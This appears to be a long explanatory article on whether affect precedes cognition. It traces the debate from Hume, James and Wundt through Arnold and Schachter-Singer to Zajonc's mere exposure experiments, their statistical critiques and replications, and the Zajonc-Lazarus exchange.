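# Does emotion come before cognition? The evidence for affective primacy in human judgement

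## What it means for affect to come first, and the views held up to the 1970s

Affective primacy is the idea that people can like, dislike or fear a thing before they have recognised what it is. Versions of it go back to the nineteenth century. It became the subject of one of the best-known disputes in psychology after the American social psychologist Robert Zajonc revived it in *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), against colleagues who held that feeling depends on prior thought. Suppose a walker sees a coiled shape on the path and jumps back before knowing whether it is a snake or a piece of rope. Whether the fear or the knowledge came first depends partly on facts about the walker's brain, and partly on what one means by "fear", "knowledge" and "first".

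### The terms

Affect, here, is any positive or negative reaction to something. It can be as faint as a slight preference for one shade of blue over another. An emotion is a bigger thing: an episode such as fear or anger, with a feeling, changes in the body, an expression and a tendency to act. The walker's jump has most of these parts and the preference for a blue has almost none of them, so evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the other. Valence is how positive or negative a stimulus or a reaction is. (Usage varies. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, in *Wilhelm Wundt's conception of affect*, keeps "affect" for changes inside the body that a person feels as valence and arousal.)

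To evaluate something is to register or judge it as good or bad. Appraisal is the broader process, conscious or not, of working out what an event means for one's goals and well-being. For example, a person who comes across an animal on a path might judge that it could bite and that there is still room to step back.

"Cognition" causes the most trouble because it has two senses. In the narrow sense it covers recognising, categorising and reasoning. In the wide sense it covers any processing of information, including the earliest stages of vision. Cognition in the wide sense came first on the path, since the walker's eyes had to register a shape before anything else could happen, and no defender of affective primacy denies this. The affective primacy hypothesis is therefore that affective reactions can arise before, and without, cognition in the narrow sense, such as recognising or categorising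 their object. The rival cognitive primacy hypothesis is that a thing must be identified or appraised before it can arouse affect.

### Four things "first" can mean

Writers on the subject have meant at least four things by primacy:

- Temporal: affect is faster than recognition.
- Causal: affect needs no prior cognition to set it off.
- Independence: affect runs on a system separate from the one that recognises and reasons.
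- Dominance: affect carries more weight in the final judgement or choice.

These claims are distinct, because one can be true when another is false. Suppose the walker's visual system roughly and unconsciously categorises the shape as snake-like, and this triggers the fear. A moment later the walker sees that it is a rope. The fear came before full recognition, so the temporal claim is true in this case, but the fear depended on categorisation, so the causal claim is false. The reverse can also happen. Suppose instead that a raw visual pattern directly triggers a bodily alarm that takes a couple of seconds to build. Recognising a rope takes a fraction of a second, so the alarm would arrive after recognition without depending on it.

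Whether affect is independent of cognition is a separate question from whether it comes first or dominates. A separate fear system might take all its input from the system that recognises objects. Damage to the fear system could then abolish the walker's fear and leave recognition intact, although in a healthy brain the fear would always come second. Equally, a single system might register something as bad a moment before identifying it as a snake. The speed of the first jolt of fear also doesn't settle whether affect will dominate. After inspecting the rope and recognising what it is, one walker may still go round it, while another laughs and steps over it.

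Storbeck and Clore (2007), who reject affective primacy, make similar distinctions in *On the interdependence of cognition and emotion*. They treat independence, automaticity (evaluating things without intending to) and the priority of evaluation over the processing of meaning as separate hypotheses, each needing its own evidence. They also argue that unconscious processing can still be cognitive, a point that recurs throughout the dispute. The walker's brain may have classified a snake even if the walker was not aware of seeing one. They cite recordings of single neurons in the visual cortex. When a picture appears for 30 milliseconds, too briefly for people to be sure of seeing it, the neurons fire in the same distinctive pattern as when it stays for a full second, only more weakly. They interpret this as evidence that the brain has identified the picture in both cases.

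A defender of affective primacy can reply, with some justification, that a distinctive firing pattern may record a shape without yet categorizing it. Even so, people's reactions to things they did not consciously see show only that affect can precede conscious recognition. Concluding that affect can occur without any recognition requires a further argument.

### From Hume to Nakashima

The best-known philosophical claim for the priority of feeling is that feeling governs reason. David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argued that reason discovers facts and finds means to ends, but that no discovery moves anyone to act unless they already want or fear something. The argument doesn't imply that passions arise before thought or without it. Hume thought many of them arise from ideas. For example, a person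 has to think of a house as their own to be proud of it.

In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), the American psychologist and philosopher William James argued that bodily changes directly follow the perception of an exciting fact, and that our feeling of those changes as they occur is the emotion. In the common-sense account, we meet a bear, are frightened and run, but James put the running before the fright. His main argument was a thought experiment in which we imagine a strong fear, then subtract the quickened heartbeat, shallow breathing, trembling lips and weakened limbs. He thought that nothing emotional would remain, only a cold judgement that the situation is dangerous.

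James needed cases in which the body reacts before any idea of danger. In one, much like the coiled shape on the path, we suddenly see a dark moving form in the woods, and our heart stops and we catch our breath "before any articulate idea of danger can arise". In another, from his own childhood, James fainted at seven or eight while stirring a bucket of horse's blood with a stick, though he had felt only curiosity.

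These anecdotes support less than they seem to. In James's sequence perception comes first, then the bodily change, then the emotion. James denied that a judgement of danger has to come between the perception and the bodily change, but weakened even that denial when discussing shame and insult, which vary with social convention. James wrote that these emotions are aroused by perceiving "intent or animus" in another person's conduct. Perceiving that someone means you ill already takes a good deal of interpretation, and a later theorist could fairly call it appraisal. James also set aside the mild pleasures of sounds, lines and colours that don't affect the pulse, which are the very reactions Zajonc would later study. The psychologist Ellsworth points out that James came to regret the "slapdash brevity" of the famous passage and tried to explain in 1894 that bodily feedback was necessary for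 emotional experience but not all there was to it, though few readers noticed the correction.

Wilhelm Wundt, the German founder of experimental psychology, made the claim that Zajonc would later adopt. In a passage that Zajonc quotes, from a textbook first published in 1896, Wundt held that when a process rises into consciousness, its affective elements become noticeable before the idea itself. One of his examples was a forgotten idea, whose affective tone can be vividly present while the idea stays in the background, much as a person may know that a name on the tip of the tongue belongs to somebody disagreeable. Wundt's claim concerns the order in which feelings and ideas reach awareness. Even if he was right about that order, it would not follow that the feeling arose independently of the idea, because an idea could cause a feeling before becoming conscious itself.

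The temporal claim can be tested by timing people's judgements, as Taizo Nakashima did in 1909. Nakashima asked people to judge a physical quality of stimuli, such as pitch, hue or temperature, and separately to say which of the same stimuli they preferred. The preference judgements were no faster, and Nakashima concluded that Wundt was wrong.

Zajonc thought the result inconclusive, for a reason that still matters in experiments that time feeling against recognition. People compare two stimuli faster the more the stimuli differ. But a difference in hue that is easy to see may be far too small to give anyone a preference. Participants shown such colours will judge hue quickly and preference slowly, whether feeling or perception naturally comes first. A fair comparison needs stimuli chosen beforehand so that the smallest noticeable difference is the same for both kinds of judgement, and Nakashima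 had not chosen them that way. The experiment therefore neither supported Wundt's idea nor gave good reason to drop it.

### Cannon and Arnold

The physiologist Walter Cannon disputed the body's part in emotion in a 1927 critique of James that became the standard one. According to Gendron and Barrett (2009) in *Reconstructing the Past*, Cannon argued that changes in the internal organs are too slow and too indistinct to feel, and that the same changes occur in emotional and non-emotional states. Macmillan's textbook *8.6 Theories of Emotion* illustrates the timing with a driver who feels fear as her car starts to skid, but whose heart starts to pound only once the car is back under control. It also describes a test of whether bodily change is enough to produce emotion. In 1924 the Spanish researcher Gregorio Marañon injected people with adrenaline and asked how they felt, and they simply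 reported the drug's physical effects.

These are serious objections to the view that emotion is the feeling of bodily change, but they have little bearing on affective primacy. If the driver feels afraid before her heart speeds up, the faster heartbeat did not cause her fear. The fear may still have come before she worked out what was happening.

Gendron and Barrett count more than 100 works on emotion between 1900 and 1960, and they dispute the conventional history, in which behaviourism then shut down research on emotion until about 1960. The standing of cognition did change around 1960. Magda Arnold's two-volume *Emotion and Personality* (1960) introduced the term "appraisal" and argued that appraisal causes emotion.

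The reasoning was older than the term. Reisenzein, in *Arnold's theory of emotion in historical perspective* (2006), finds the same argument in the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, whom Arnold had almost certainly not read. Meinong argued that joy is always about something, and that a person must apprehend that thing to feel joy about it. Because apprehending is cognitive, he concluded that emotion presupposes cognition.

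In Arnold's account, a person first acquires a factual belief, for instance that there is a snake on the path, and then evaluates the fact as good or bad for themselves. The two beliefs together cause the emotion, which Arnold took to be a felt tendency to approach or avoid. Which emotion it is depends on whether the object is good or bad, whether it is present or only possible, and how easily the person can deal with it. In this scheme, a person feels fear towards a bad event that has not happened yet and looks too difficult to cope with.

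Arnold described this evaluation as typically "direct, immediate, intuitive", though critics have often taken it to be too slow for a case like the walker's. Reisenzein suggests that it often involves only retrieving an earlier judgement from memory. Arnold also allowed that one need not know the object accurately. The theory therefore covers a walker who mistakes a rope for a snake, since a false belief can be as frightening as a true one.

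The argument from object-directedness shows only that fear needs an object of some sort, not that the walker must have identified that object as a snake. "That thing there" may be enough. Arnold's theory also had less support for simple feelings, such as the pleasure of smelling a rose, which she distinguished from emotions. She held that appraisal lies behind these too, but admitted that introspection gave no evidence of it. In such cases appraisal was a "hypothetical construct", added so that the theory would cover them.

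### The adrenaline experiment

Two years later the American social psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed that an emotion is bodily arousal plus a thought about what caused it. In their account, arousal determines how intense the emotion is, but it feels much the same in joy and in anger, so the thought determines which emotion one has. The proposal kept James's view that bodily feelings are part of emotion and accepted Cannon's point that these feelings are too alike to tell emotions apart.

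They told male students that they were testing the effect of a vitamin on eyesight, and injected them with adrenaline or a placebo. They correctly told some of the adrenaline group that their hearts would pound and their hands would shake. They told others nothing about side effects, and in one part of the study they gave a further group a false list. Each student then waited in a room with an accomplice, who either fooled around with paper planes and a hula hoop or grew steadily angrier over an insulting questionnaire. They predicted that students who could not explain their arousal would catch the accomplice's mood, while those who knew the true side effects would attribute their racing hearts to the injection.

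In the cheerful condition, students without the true explanation reported feeling happier than those who had it. The differences between adrenaline and placebo were much weaker, and Schachter wrote the same year, with Ladd Wheeler, that they were significant "at best, at borderline levels". *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019), a post on the blog Replication Index, discusses that admission alongside Schachter and Wheeler's follow-up, in which people watched a funny film after adrenaline, a placebo or a sedative. Observers' ratings of amusement fell in the predicted order, but adrenaline and placebo did not differ significantly. Schachter and Wheeler still counted the study as support.

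Replication Index also makes much of a letter in which Schachter complained to an editor that "Nothing was tested". That is a little unfair, because he was complaining that the journal had printed "ns", for "not significant", in four tables where nobody had run a test. This is embarrassing, but he was not saying that nothing in the whole experiment had been tested.

Later accounts disagree about whether the 1962 results were replicated. Macmillan's *37.1 Emotion*, a text for students, says that dozens of experiments have replicated the discovery, and cites a 1983 review by Reisenzein as part of its support. Reisenzein has since listed that review among those that reached sceptical conclusions. The notes to Barrett's book *How Emotions are Made* say that later experiments could not replicate the results. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the finding. There is reasonable support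 for the claim that people sometimes mistake leftover arousal, from exercise for example, for part of an emotion. The broader claim that every emotion consists of arousal plus a label lacks such support, and the 1962 data never came close to showing it.

Psychologists at the time mostly took the experiment as evidence that emotion depends on cognition. The historian Dror, in *Deconstructing the "Two Factors"* (2017), thinks this misidentifies what was new in it. In Dror's account, the theory grew out of Schachter's earlier research on social influence and was remarkable for making arousal of the sympathetic nervous system an essential part of every emotion. Either way, the experiment has little bearing on the walker, because it concerned how people tell euphoria from anger when a drug has aroused them, and nobody in it had to like or fear an object they had not recognised.

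### Affect as the last stage

By the late 1970s most cognitive psychologists were not debating these questions. Zajonc found no entries for "affect", "emotion" or "feeling" in the indexes of the major books on cognition. A six-volume, 2,133-page handbook of learning and cognition had one entry for affect and one for attitude, both in a chapter by a social psychologist.

Theories of the period that included affect placed it last. Zajonc drew the typical model as a row of boxes. The senses first encode the stimulus physically, and after further encoding the mind represents what the thing is and what features it has. The mind then evaluates each feature, weights it, and combines the results into an overall judgement. The person likes or dislikes the thing only after this judgement. On this model, the walker on the path would have to register the coil, the scales and the length, identify a snake,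 and recall that snakes are dangerous before feeling afraid.

The model suits some choices quite well, such as comparing two flats on rent and distance from work, but as a general account of affect it rested largely on assumption. It can be tested in a laboratory, because it implies that people should not reliably prefer something they cannot tell apart from things they have never seen.

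## Zajonc's case that liking needs no recognition, 1968 to 1980

By 1980 Zajonc had experiments in which people seemed to like things without recognising them. The experiments grew out of his earlier work on repeated exposure. *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to improve a person's attitude to it, without any reward or new information about it. By "mere" exposure Zajonc meant only that the person was able to perceive the thing. Psychologists call the resulting rise in liking the mere exposure effect.

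### The 1968 experiments

Some of Zajonc's evidence came from word counts. A hundred students picked the word with the better meaning from each of 154 pairs of opposites, and in 126 pairs that word was also the more common one in print. Zajonc admitted that correlations like this can't separate cause from effect. People may like roses because there are so many of them, or they may grow so many because they like them.

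Zajonc therefore ran experiments in which he controlled how often people saw each item. In the first, he told 72 students that they were learning to pronounce foreign words. He showed them nonsense words such as "nansoma" for about two seconds at a time, and they repeated each one aloud. Every student saw two of the twelve words 25 times, two 10 times, and the rest five times, twice, once or never. He rotated the words between groups so that a pleasant-sounding word could not produce the result by itself. He then told the students that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, whether each meant something good or bad. All twelve words got better ratings from students who had seen them at least five times than from students who had seen them twice or less.

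Repeating a word also makes it easier to say, which might have explained the result. Zajonc replaced the words with characters that looked Chinese and asked students only to look at them. Eleven of the twelve characters showed the effect. When he used yearbook photographs of men's faces instead, nine of the twelve showed it.

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two raised them about as much as going from ten to twenty. This would explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, which people have met thousands of times. Only the students who saw photographs rated liking directly, while the others guessed at meanings.

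Zajonc's explanation in 1968 was that people and animals are wary of anything new, and that the wariness fades when nothing bad happens. He measured skin conductance responses, the brief rises in conductance that go with arousal, while people looked at the nonsense words. The responses shrank as a word was repeated and levelled off after seven or eight showings. That fits fading wariness, but fading wariness can't fully explain the ratings in the other experiments, which were still rising at 25 exposures.

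### Why recognition seemed necessary

Most theorists thought that repeated exposure made people like an object more because they came to recognise it. Edward Titchener wrote in 1910 that recognising something gives a person a "glow of warmth, a sense of ownership, a feeling of intimacy". Later, Albert Harrison argued that a new object calls up several conflicting responses, which is unpleasant, and that the conflict fades as the object becomes familiar. Daniel Berlyne argued that liking depends on arousal, which depends on how novel or complex a person finds the object. All of these accounts require the person to first register, in some way, how familiar the object is, so earlier exposures should not increase their liking for an object they take to be new.

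Margaret Matlin tested whether liking depends on recognition in 1971, using made-up words that looked Turkish. She showed people some of the words three or six times, mixed these with words she had not shown, and asked how much they liked each word and whether they had seen it before. People gave higher ratings to words they thought they had seen. But among the words they took to be new, they preferred the ones Matlin had shown them. Zajonc counted this as the first sign that theorists had overstated the role of recognition.

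In a reply, *Thinking and Feeling*, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum (1981) pointed out a flaw in this inference. He made up a set of data in which exposure affected liking only through recognition. Each imaginary word produced an inner sense of recognition, which was stronger on average if the person had met the word before. The liking score was this inner sense plus random error, and the familiarity score was the same inner sense plus a separate random error. Words with a familiarity score above 3 counted as ones the person called old.

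| Word | Matlin's real liking ratings | Birnbaum's invented ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Met before, called old | 4.90 | 4.33 |
| Met before, called new | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Not met before, called old | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Not met before, called new | 3.90 | 1.67 |

The two sets have the same pattern, including the tie in the middle. They match because a yes-or-no answer is only a rough measure of the sense of recognition behind it. Among the invented words called new, that sense averaged 2 for words the person had met and 0.67 for the others, which produced the difference in liking. We would therefore expect Matlin's result even if all the liking came through recognition.

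Birnbaum's defence, however, treats recognition as an inner state that can make a person like a word more even while the person says the word is new. This is very different from Titchener's description of recognition as a glow of warmth.

### Two causal models

Zajonc and Richard Moreland had meanwhile run a similar test with Japanese ideographs, showing each one 0, 1, 3, 9 or 27 times. People later failed to recognise many of them, including some they had seen 27 times. Among the ideographs people judged unfamiliar, the number of exposures still correlated with liking, at .43 in one experiment and .50 in another. These correlations have the same weakness as Matlin's averages.

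Moreland and Zajonc then fitted two causal models to the ratings. In one, exposure affected liking only through recognition. In the other, exposure affected recognition and liking separately, with path coefficients of .53 and .66 respectively. (A path coefficient measures how strongly one variable influences another, with 0 meaning no influence.) The recognition-only model had a chi-square of 83.6 on 6 degrees of freedom, compared with 39.0 on 5 for the model with a direct path to liking.

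Chi-square here measures how far the correlations implied by a model depart from those in the data, so lower is better. Adding the direct path lowered it by 44.6, a big improvement for one extra path, but the resulting 39.0 is still a poor fit. With 5 degrees of freedom, a correct model would exceed about 11 only one time in twenty. Taken at face value, both models fail this test, and if both are wrong, the better fit of one need not be due to the direct path.

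The chi-square values themselves are also doubtful. Birnbaum and Mellers (1979), in *One-Mediator Model of Exposure Effects Is Still Viable*, noted that Moreland and Zajonc had treated ten ratings from each of 40 people as 400 independent observations. Chi-square grows in proportion to the number of observations. If each person counts only once, the values fall to roughly 8 and 4. Neither model fails at those values, and the difference between the two values only just reaches the usual threshold for significance. The right count is probably between 40 and 400.

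Birnbaum and Mellers also had a better-fitting model with no direct path. They noticed that familiarity ratings, recognition accuracy and confidence all departed from a straight line as exposures increased, two of them in much the same way. When they allowed the errors in these three measures to correlate, chi-square fell to 6.22 on 2 degrees of freedom. When they put the direct path back in, its value was .04 and the fit did not improve. Adding three correlations after seeing the data made a good fit easier to get, but they still showed that a recognition-only account remained possible, which was all they needed to do.

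Moreland and Zajonc replied that if a single inner state lies behind both recognition and liking, it might as well be called affect. Birnbaum and Mellers dismissed this as a question of naming, but it has some substance, because feelings can influence how familiar something seems. In *When Does Contextual Positivity Influence Judgments of Familiarity?*, Weil, Palma and Gawronski showed people Chinese characters that had not appeared earlier in the study. People called a character familiar more often after a pleasant picture than after an unpleasant one, but no more often than after a neutral one. In an earlier series, the same researchers had found an effect of this kind in only two of seven experiments. So familiarity and liking may be linked partly because feelings affect how familiar things seem, though this effect is not very dependable.

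### Melodies and octagons

A stronger test would prevent recognition instead of correcting for it afterwards. William Wilson attempted this in a 1975 study. He played random sequences of tones into one ear while a story played in the other, and people had to check the story against a printed text. Each sequence played five times. When Wilson later mixed these sequences with new ones and played them without distraction, people told old from new 59 per cent of the time in one experiment and 53 per cent in another, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

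They nevertheless liked the old melodies better, by 4.12 to 3.30 in the first experiment and 3.66 to 3.03 in the second. Zajonc wrote that liking also rose with felt familiarity, but it did so only in the first experiment. In the second, people rated old melodies 3.85 on average when they took them to be new and 3.51 when they recognised them, which counts against the view that recognition produces the liking. Birnbaum answered that the second experiment had only 24 participants, that exposure correlated weakly with both liking (.18) and recognition (.10), and that a single inner state could produce roughly these figures if the recognition test measured it poorly.

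Wilson then changed his surname to Kunst-Wilson and worked with Zajonc on a visual version, which became central to the 1980 argument. In *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) used 20 irregular black octagons, divided into two sets of ten. Each of 24 people saw one set, with every shape shown five times, for one millisecond each time, through filters that dimmed the image. The experimenters chose these conditions because they had reduced recognition to chance in preliminary trials. People were told that they would not really be able to see anything, and only said when a flash had occurred.

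In the second part, each person saw ten pairs of octagons for a full second, with one old and one new shape in each pair. They said which shape they liked better and which they thought they had seen before. Half judged liking first and half judged recognition first. They correctly identified the old shape 48 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, but preferred it 60 per cent of the time. The two sets of shapes swapped roles between participants, so the preference can't be because one set was prettier.

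Sixty per cent of 240 choices is a small effect, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The same margin applies to the recognition score, so true recognition might have been a little above chance. The best evidence that the two judgements differed comes from comparing them within each person. Seventeen people separated old from new better by liking, 4 by recognition, and 3 equally well by either. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

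People were also more confident about what they liked than about what they recognised, averaging 2.29 against 1.60 on a three-point scale. One reason could be that nobody can be wrong about their own preferences. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc tried to remove this difference by telling a new group that art critics had judged the shapes and asking only which shape felt more familiar. Zajonc reported that the results "did not change a great deal", but his figures show that the gap in confidence fell from 0.69 to 0.40, so a fair part of it probably came from fear of a wrong answer.

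### "Preferences need no inferences"

Zajonc's 1980 paper was subtitled "Preferences Need No Inferences", and the octagons were one part of its much broader argument. Zajonc held that affect comes from a system separate from cognition and partly independent of it. He supported this with a list of ways in which liking differs from judgements of fact.

One difference is that affect is inescapable. We may not notice the colour of a stranger's hair, but we can hardly avoid finding the stranger pleasant or unpleasant. Affect is also hard to put into words. When asked why we like someone, we say they are "nice" or "interesting", which describes our reaction more than the person. Affect is hard to revoke, too. Someone can persuade us that guests at a party will drink more bourbon than scotch, but not that we prefer scotch when we feel we don't.

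For this last point Zajonc cited experiments in which people succeeded or failed at a task and then learned that the experimenter had rigged the result. They kept their impression of their own ability anyway. But an impression of one's ability is a belief as much as a feeling, so the case doesn't separate affect from cognition very well. The claim also seems hard to reconcile with the exposure effect, in which five brief flashes are enough to shift a preference. Zajonc could reply that experience changes affect more easily than argument does. That is plausible for spinach, one of his examples, since children are rarely argued into liking it.

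If people can like a shape they can't recognise, something about the shape must set off the liking. Zajonc proposed that affect responds to features he called "preferenda", as opposed to the "discriminanda" we use to tell things apart. He thought preferenda were gross, vague and global, and that they depended on the person's internal state as well as on the object. His main example was colour. Brightness, hue and saturation account for nearly all the differences people see between colours, but Zajonc doubted that anyone could discover these dimensions from people's colour preferences.

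Zajonc admitted that he could not be very specific about preferenda, and the octagon experiment shows why the idea is difficult. A shape that was old for one participant was new for another, so no feature of the shape alone could have produced the preference. The preference had to come from a trace that the earlier flashes left in the person, and that trace had to be detailed enough to distinguish some irregular octagons from others. Such a record of the shapes a person has seen looks a good deal like memory, even if the person can't consult it.

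Zajonc also suggested how affect might be fast. Many affective judgements have only two possible answers, such as safe or dangerous. Engineers had shown that a circuit made of unreliable relays can be highly reliable if enough of them do the same job in parallel. In the same way, several crude signals that something is bad might add up to a quick and fairly dependable verdict. Deciding whether one has seen a particular face before is harder, because knowing that it is a man's face doesn't settle the matter. Zajonc called this idea speculative, but in presenting it he described affect, recognition and the identification of features as three forms of categorisation, and this may have conceded more than he intended. If reacting to something as dangerous is already a way of categorising it, then his claim is that coarse categorising comes before fine categorising, which many of his opponents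 could accept.

Elsewhere in the paper, Zajonc was careful about what the experiments had shown. He wrote that objects need to be "cognized very little" to arouse affect, which still implies some cognition. He said that some discrimination "must have taken place" with the octagons, at a level people were not aware of. He ended by saying that his language had been stronger than the logic or the evidence could justify.

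He was right to be cautious about speed. People took an average of 2.76 seconds to say which octagon they liked and 2.97 seconds to say which they had seen before. Zajonc called the difference borderline significant, while Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc called it not significant. Either way, answers that take nearly three seconds reveal very little about the order of events in the first fraction of a second. The octagon experiment is mainly evidence about whether liking depends on conscious recognition.

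### Fluency

In 1987 George Mandler and colleagues repeated the octagon experiment and added some questions that had nothing to do with feeling. They also found that people preferred old shapes that they could not recognise. But people tended to choose the old shape in a pair when asked which was brighter, and also when asked which was darker. Since a shape can't be both brighter and darker than its neighbour, earlier exposure must have made the old shape stand out in some general way. On this view, people used that to answer whatever question they were asked, and liking had no special status.

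Mandler's participants did not choose the old shapes when asked which they disliked, although a purely general effect of exposure should have led them to do so. John Seamon and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 1998 and found that exposure had no reliable influence on judgements of brightness or darkness, but made people like the old shapes and dislike the new ones. So the brightness finding, which textbooks often use against Zajonc, is in some doubt.

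The most popular successor to Mandler's idea is the perceptual fluency account. Seeing a shape once makes it slightly easier to process visually the next time. People feel this ease without knowing where it comes from and, when asked whether they like the shape, take the ease as a sign that it is attractive. The ease may also be mildly pleasant in itself. When experimenters make a picture easier to process, the cheek muscles that viewers use to smile become more active.

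If this is right, people should discount the ease when they can see another reason for it. In *Mere exposure effect*, Willems and Van der Linden (2006) varied the quality of the pictures in three experiments and found that earlier exposure influenced people's responses less when the quality was high. Sharp pictures are easy to see, so people presumably attributed some of the ease to the quality.

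The account doesn't easily explain the octagon results. Ease of processing is also a clue that one has seen something before, and Weil and colleagues describe experiments in which people use it that way, so people should have called the fluent octagons old. They probably failed to do so because the two questions made them behave differently. When asked what they liked, people went with their overall impression, whereas when asked what they had seen, they looked for a corner or an angle they remembered, and a one-millisecond flash had left them no such memory. In support of this, Weil and colleagues cite experiments in which the exposure effect disappeared when people examined the stimuli analytically. The contrast between 48 and 60 per cent could then reflect two strategies for using the same information rather than two systems.

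The fluency account is compatible with part of Zajonc's case. People would still prefer shapes they could not consciously recognise, and they would do so without inferring anything from known features, unless taking ease of processing for attractiveness counts as an inference. But the preference would depend on memory and on how the visual system processes the shape, which are both cognition in the wide sense. Whether it also involves recognition in the narrow sense depends on whether recognition can be unconscious.

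### How the findings have held up

Attempts to reproduce the effect without recognition have had mixed results. Mandler recorded failures to replicate the octagon experiment in an unpublished note of 1982, but succeeded in 1987. Several other groups reported successes in the 1980s. In a 1989 meta-analysis of two decades of exposure experiments, Robert Bornstein concluded that exposure had substantially larger effects when people did not consciously perceive the stimuli. If he was right, this suggests that recognition interferes with the liking it was supposed to explain. One possible reason is that people who know they have seen something before can attribute their reaction to having seen it.

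Direct comparisons have not settled whether brief exposure raises liking more than long exposure. In 1992 Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino found a larger effect for stimuli shown for 5 milliseconds than for 500. In 1995 Murphy, Monahan and Zajonc, in *Additivity of Nonconscious Affect*, showed ideographs to 140 students for either 4 milliseconds or a full second, as part of a study of hidden primes, and found that liking rose by about the same amount at both durations. In 2007 Ben Newell and David Shanks compared 40 milliseconds with 400 in three experiments. They found a rise in liking only with the longest and most frequent exposures, when people could also recognise what they had seen. Differences in timing and procedure may explain the conflicting results, but an effect that Bornstein thought was especially strong should not be so hard to find.

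In 1993, Fox and Burns's *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold* reported three experiments that failed to find the effect, whether or not the stimuli had a meaning. Recognition also seems to help with brand logos. Stafford and Grimes (2012), in *Memory Enhances the Mere Exposure Effect*, found that people were more likely to prefer a logo they recognised, even when they were mistaken about having seen it, which is close to what Titchener would have predicted. Too many experiments have found liking without recognition to dismiss it, but it now seems to occur only under some conditions, which nobody has identified, and it can't support the general theory that Zajonc built on it.

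Much more evidence supports the ordinary effect, in which people can see the items clearly, although it has limits that Zajonc's logarithmic curve did not show. In *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) combined 268 estimates of how responses change with repetition. Liking typically rose at first and then fell as exposures continued, and they concluded that no existing theory adequately explained the results.

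The exposure effect has also been less reliable for faces, which gave Zajonc his least consistent results in 1968. In *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (2022), Young describes how Jason Chow and colleagues hoped to help older people settle into a care home by repeatedly showing them photographs of the staff and residents. When they tested the idea, they could not replicate the effect for faces.

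## Lazarus's reply and the theories of fast appraisal, from 1981

Richard Lazarus, a psychologist at Berkeley, took Zajonc's 1980 paper as a challenge to his own work, although Zajonc had named no particular opponent. Lazarus had argued since the early 1960s that how upset people get depends on what they take an event to mean for them. He published a short reply in 1981 and a fuller one in 1982. Zajonc answered in 1984, and Lazarus replied again in the same issue of *American Psychologist*.

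### The film experiments

Lazarus already had experimental evidence that appraisal affects emotion. In 1964 Joseph Speisman, Lazarus and colleagues showed people *Subincision*, a silent film in which Aboriginal Australian men perform crude operations on the genitals of adolescent boys as part of an initiation. Some people watched it in silence, and others heard one of three commentaries. The "trauma" commentary dwelt on the pain and danger. The "denial" commentary made light of the harm and said the boys were glad to take part. The third described the rite in the detached tone of an anthropologist. Compared with silence, the trauma commentary increased the bodily signs of stress and the other two reduced them.

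The same year, Lazarus and Alfert gave people the reassuring account before the film instead of during it, and this worked even better. People who tended to deny threats, according to a personality test, reported being less disturbed than other viewers, but their bodies showed more stress. If an appraisal produces the whole emotion, it is hard to say which of these responses reflects the appraisal.

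*The self-control of emotional reactions to a stressful film* (Koriat, Melkman and colleagues, 1972), which Lazarus co-wrote, described the series as work on changing emotional reactions by altering people's appraisal of an event. The film experiments show that appraisal can strengthen or weaken an emotion. Zajonc could accept this, because the dispute was about whether an emotion can ever arise without an appraisal. Changing the soundtrack could not settle that question, because even people who watched without sound could see and appraise what was happening to the boys.

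### Appraisal without deliberation

In 1982 Lazarus maintained that no emotion arises without an appraisal, but he held that an appraisal need not be deliberate, conscious or rational, and that a person can make one on incomplete information. He thought Zajonc was relying on a model borrowed from computers, in which the mind builds up meaning step by step from meaningless bits, so appraisal must be slow. Lazarus thought people often grasp the meaning of a situation at once, as the walker might see danger in a coiled outline without first working out that it has scales.

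Lazarus could support the idea of unconscious appraisal with one of his own early experiments. In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, Lazarus (1991) describes a 1951 experiment in which he and Robert McCleary paired some nonsense syllables with a painful electric shock. They then flashed these and other syllables too quickly for people to recognise them reliably. Even when people named the wrong syllable, their skin conductance rose more for syllables that had been paired with the shock. An earlier study had found a similar difference with words such as "whore", but people may have seen those words and been too embarrassed to say so, which was not a problem with nonsense syllables.

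Lazarus concluded that people had unconsciously appraised the syllables as threatening. Critics accepted the data but disputed this interpretation. In 1953 Bricker and Chapanis found that people whose first guess was wrong did better than chance on their second, so a wrong answer didn't mean they had seen nothing useful. Zajonc could have called the same sweating an affective reaction without recognition. The experiment measured only sweating, so its results fit both his description and Lazarus's.

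### Zajonc's answer and the problem of testing

In 1984 Zajonc drew on evidence from beyond the exposure experiments. He pointed out that babies and animals show affect although they can do little reasoning. Rats learn to avoid a taste even if they are under anaesthetic when the nausea sets in. Drugs, hormones and electrical stimulation of the brain can change a person's mood without any event for the person to appraise. Zajonc granted that no single finding behind the 1980 paper was conclusive, but thought that together they made affect independent of cognition a clear possibility.

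Zajonc's main objection, however, was that Lazarus had made the claim impossible to test. Lazarus assumed that an appraisal had taken place whenever an emotion occurred. If nobody could find the appraisal, he could say that it was unconscious, very fast or very crude. If even that seemed unlikely, he could say that the reaction was not an emotion. Zajonc wanted the definition of cognition to require at least some mental work on sensory input, so that bare sensation would not count. He also objected that Lazarus had included appraisal in the definition of emotion, so no experiment could separate the two.

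In his reply, *On the primacy of cognition*, Lazarus (1984) questioned what counts as an emotion and whether a sensory preference does. In his view, liking one octagon better than another is not an emotion, because the person has nothing at stake. He also excluded startle, the automatic jump at a sudden bang, because it is a reflex. *Theories of Emotion*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also separates emotions from reflexes. Being laid off can make one person angry and another delighted, depending on how each evaluates it, whereas a reflex is a direct response to a stimulus. Finally, Lazarus said that he could not prove that appraisal was present and that Zajonc could not prove that it was absent.

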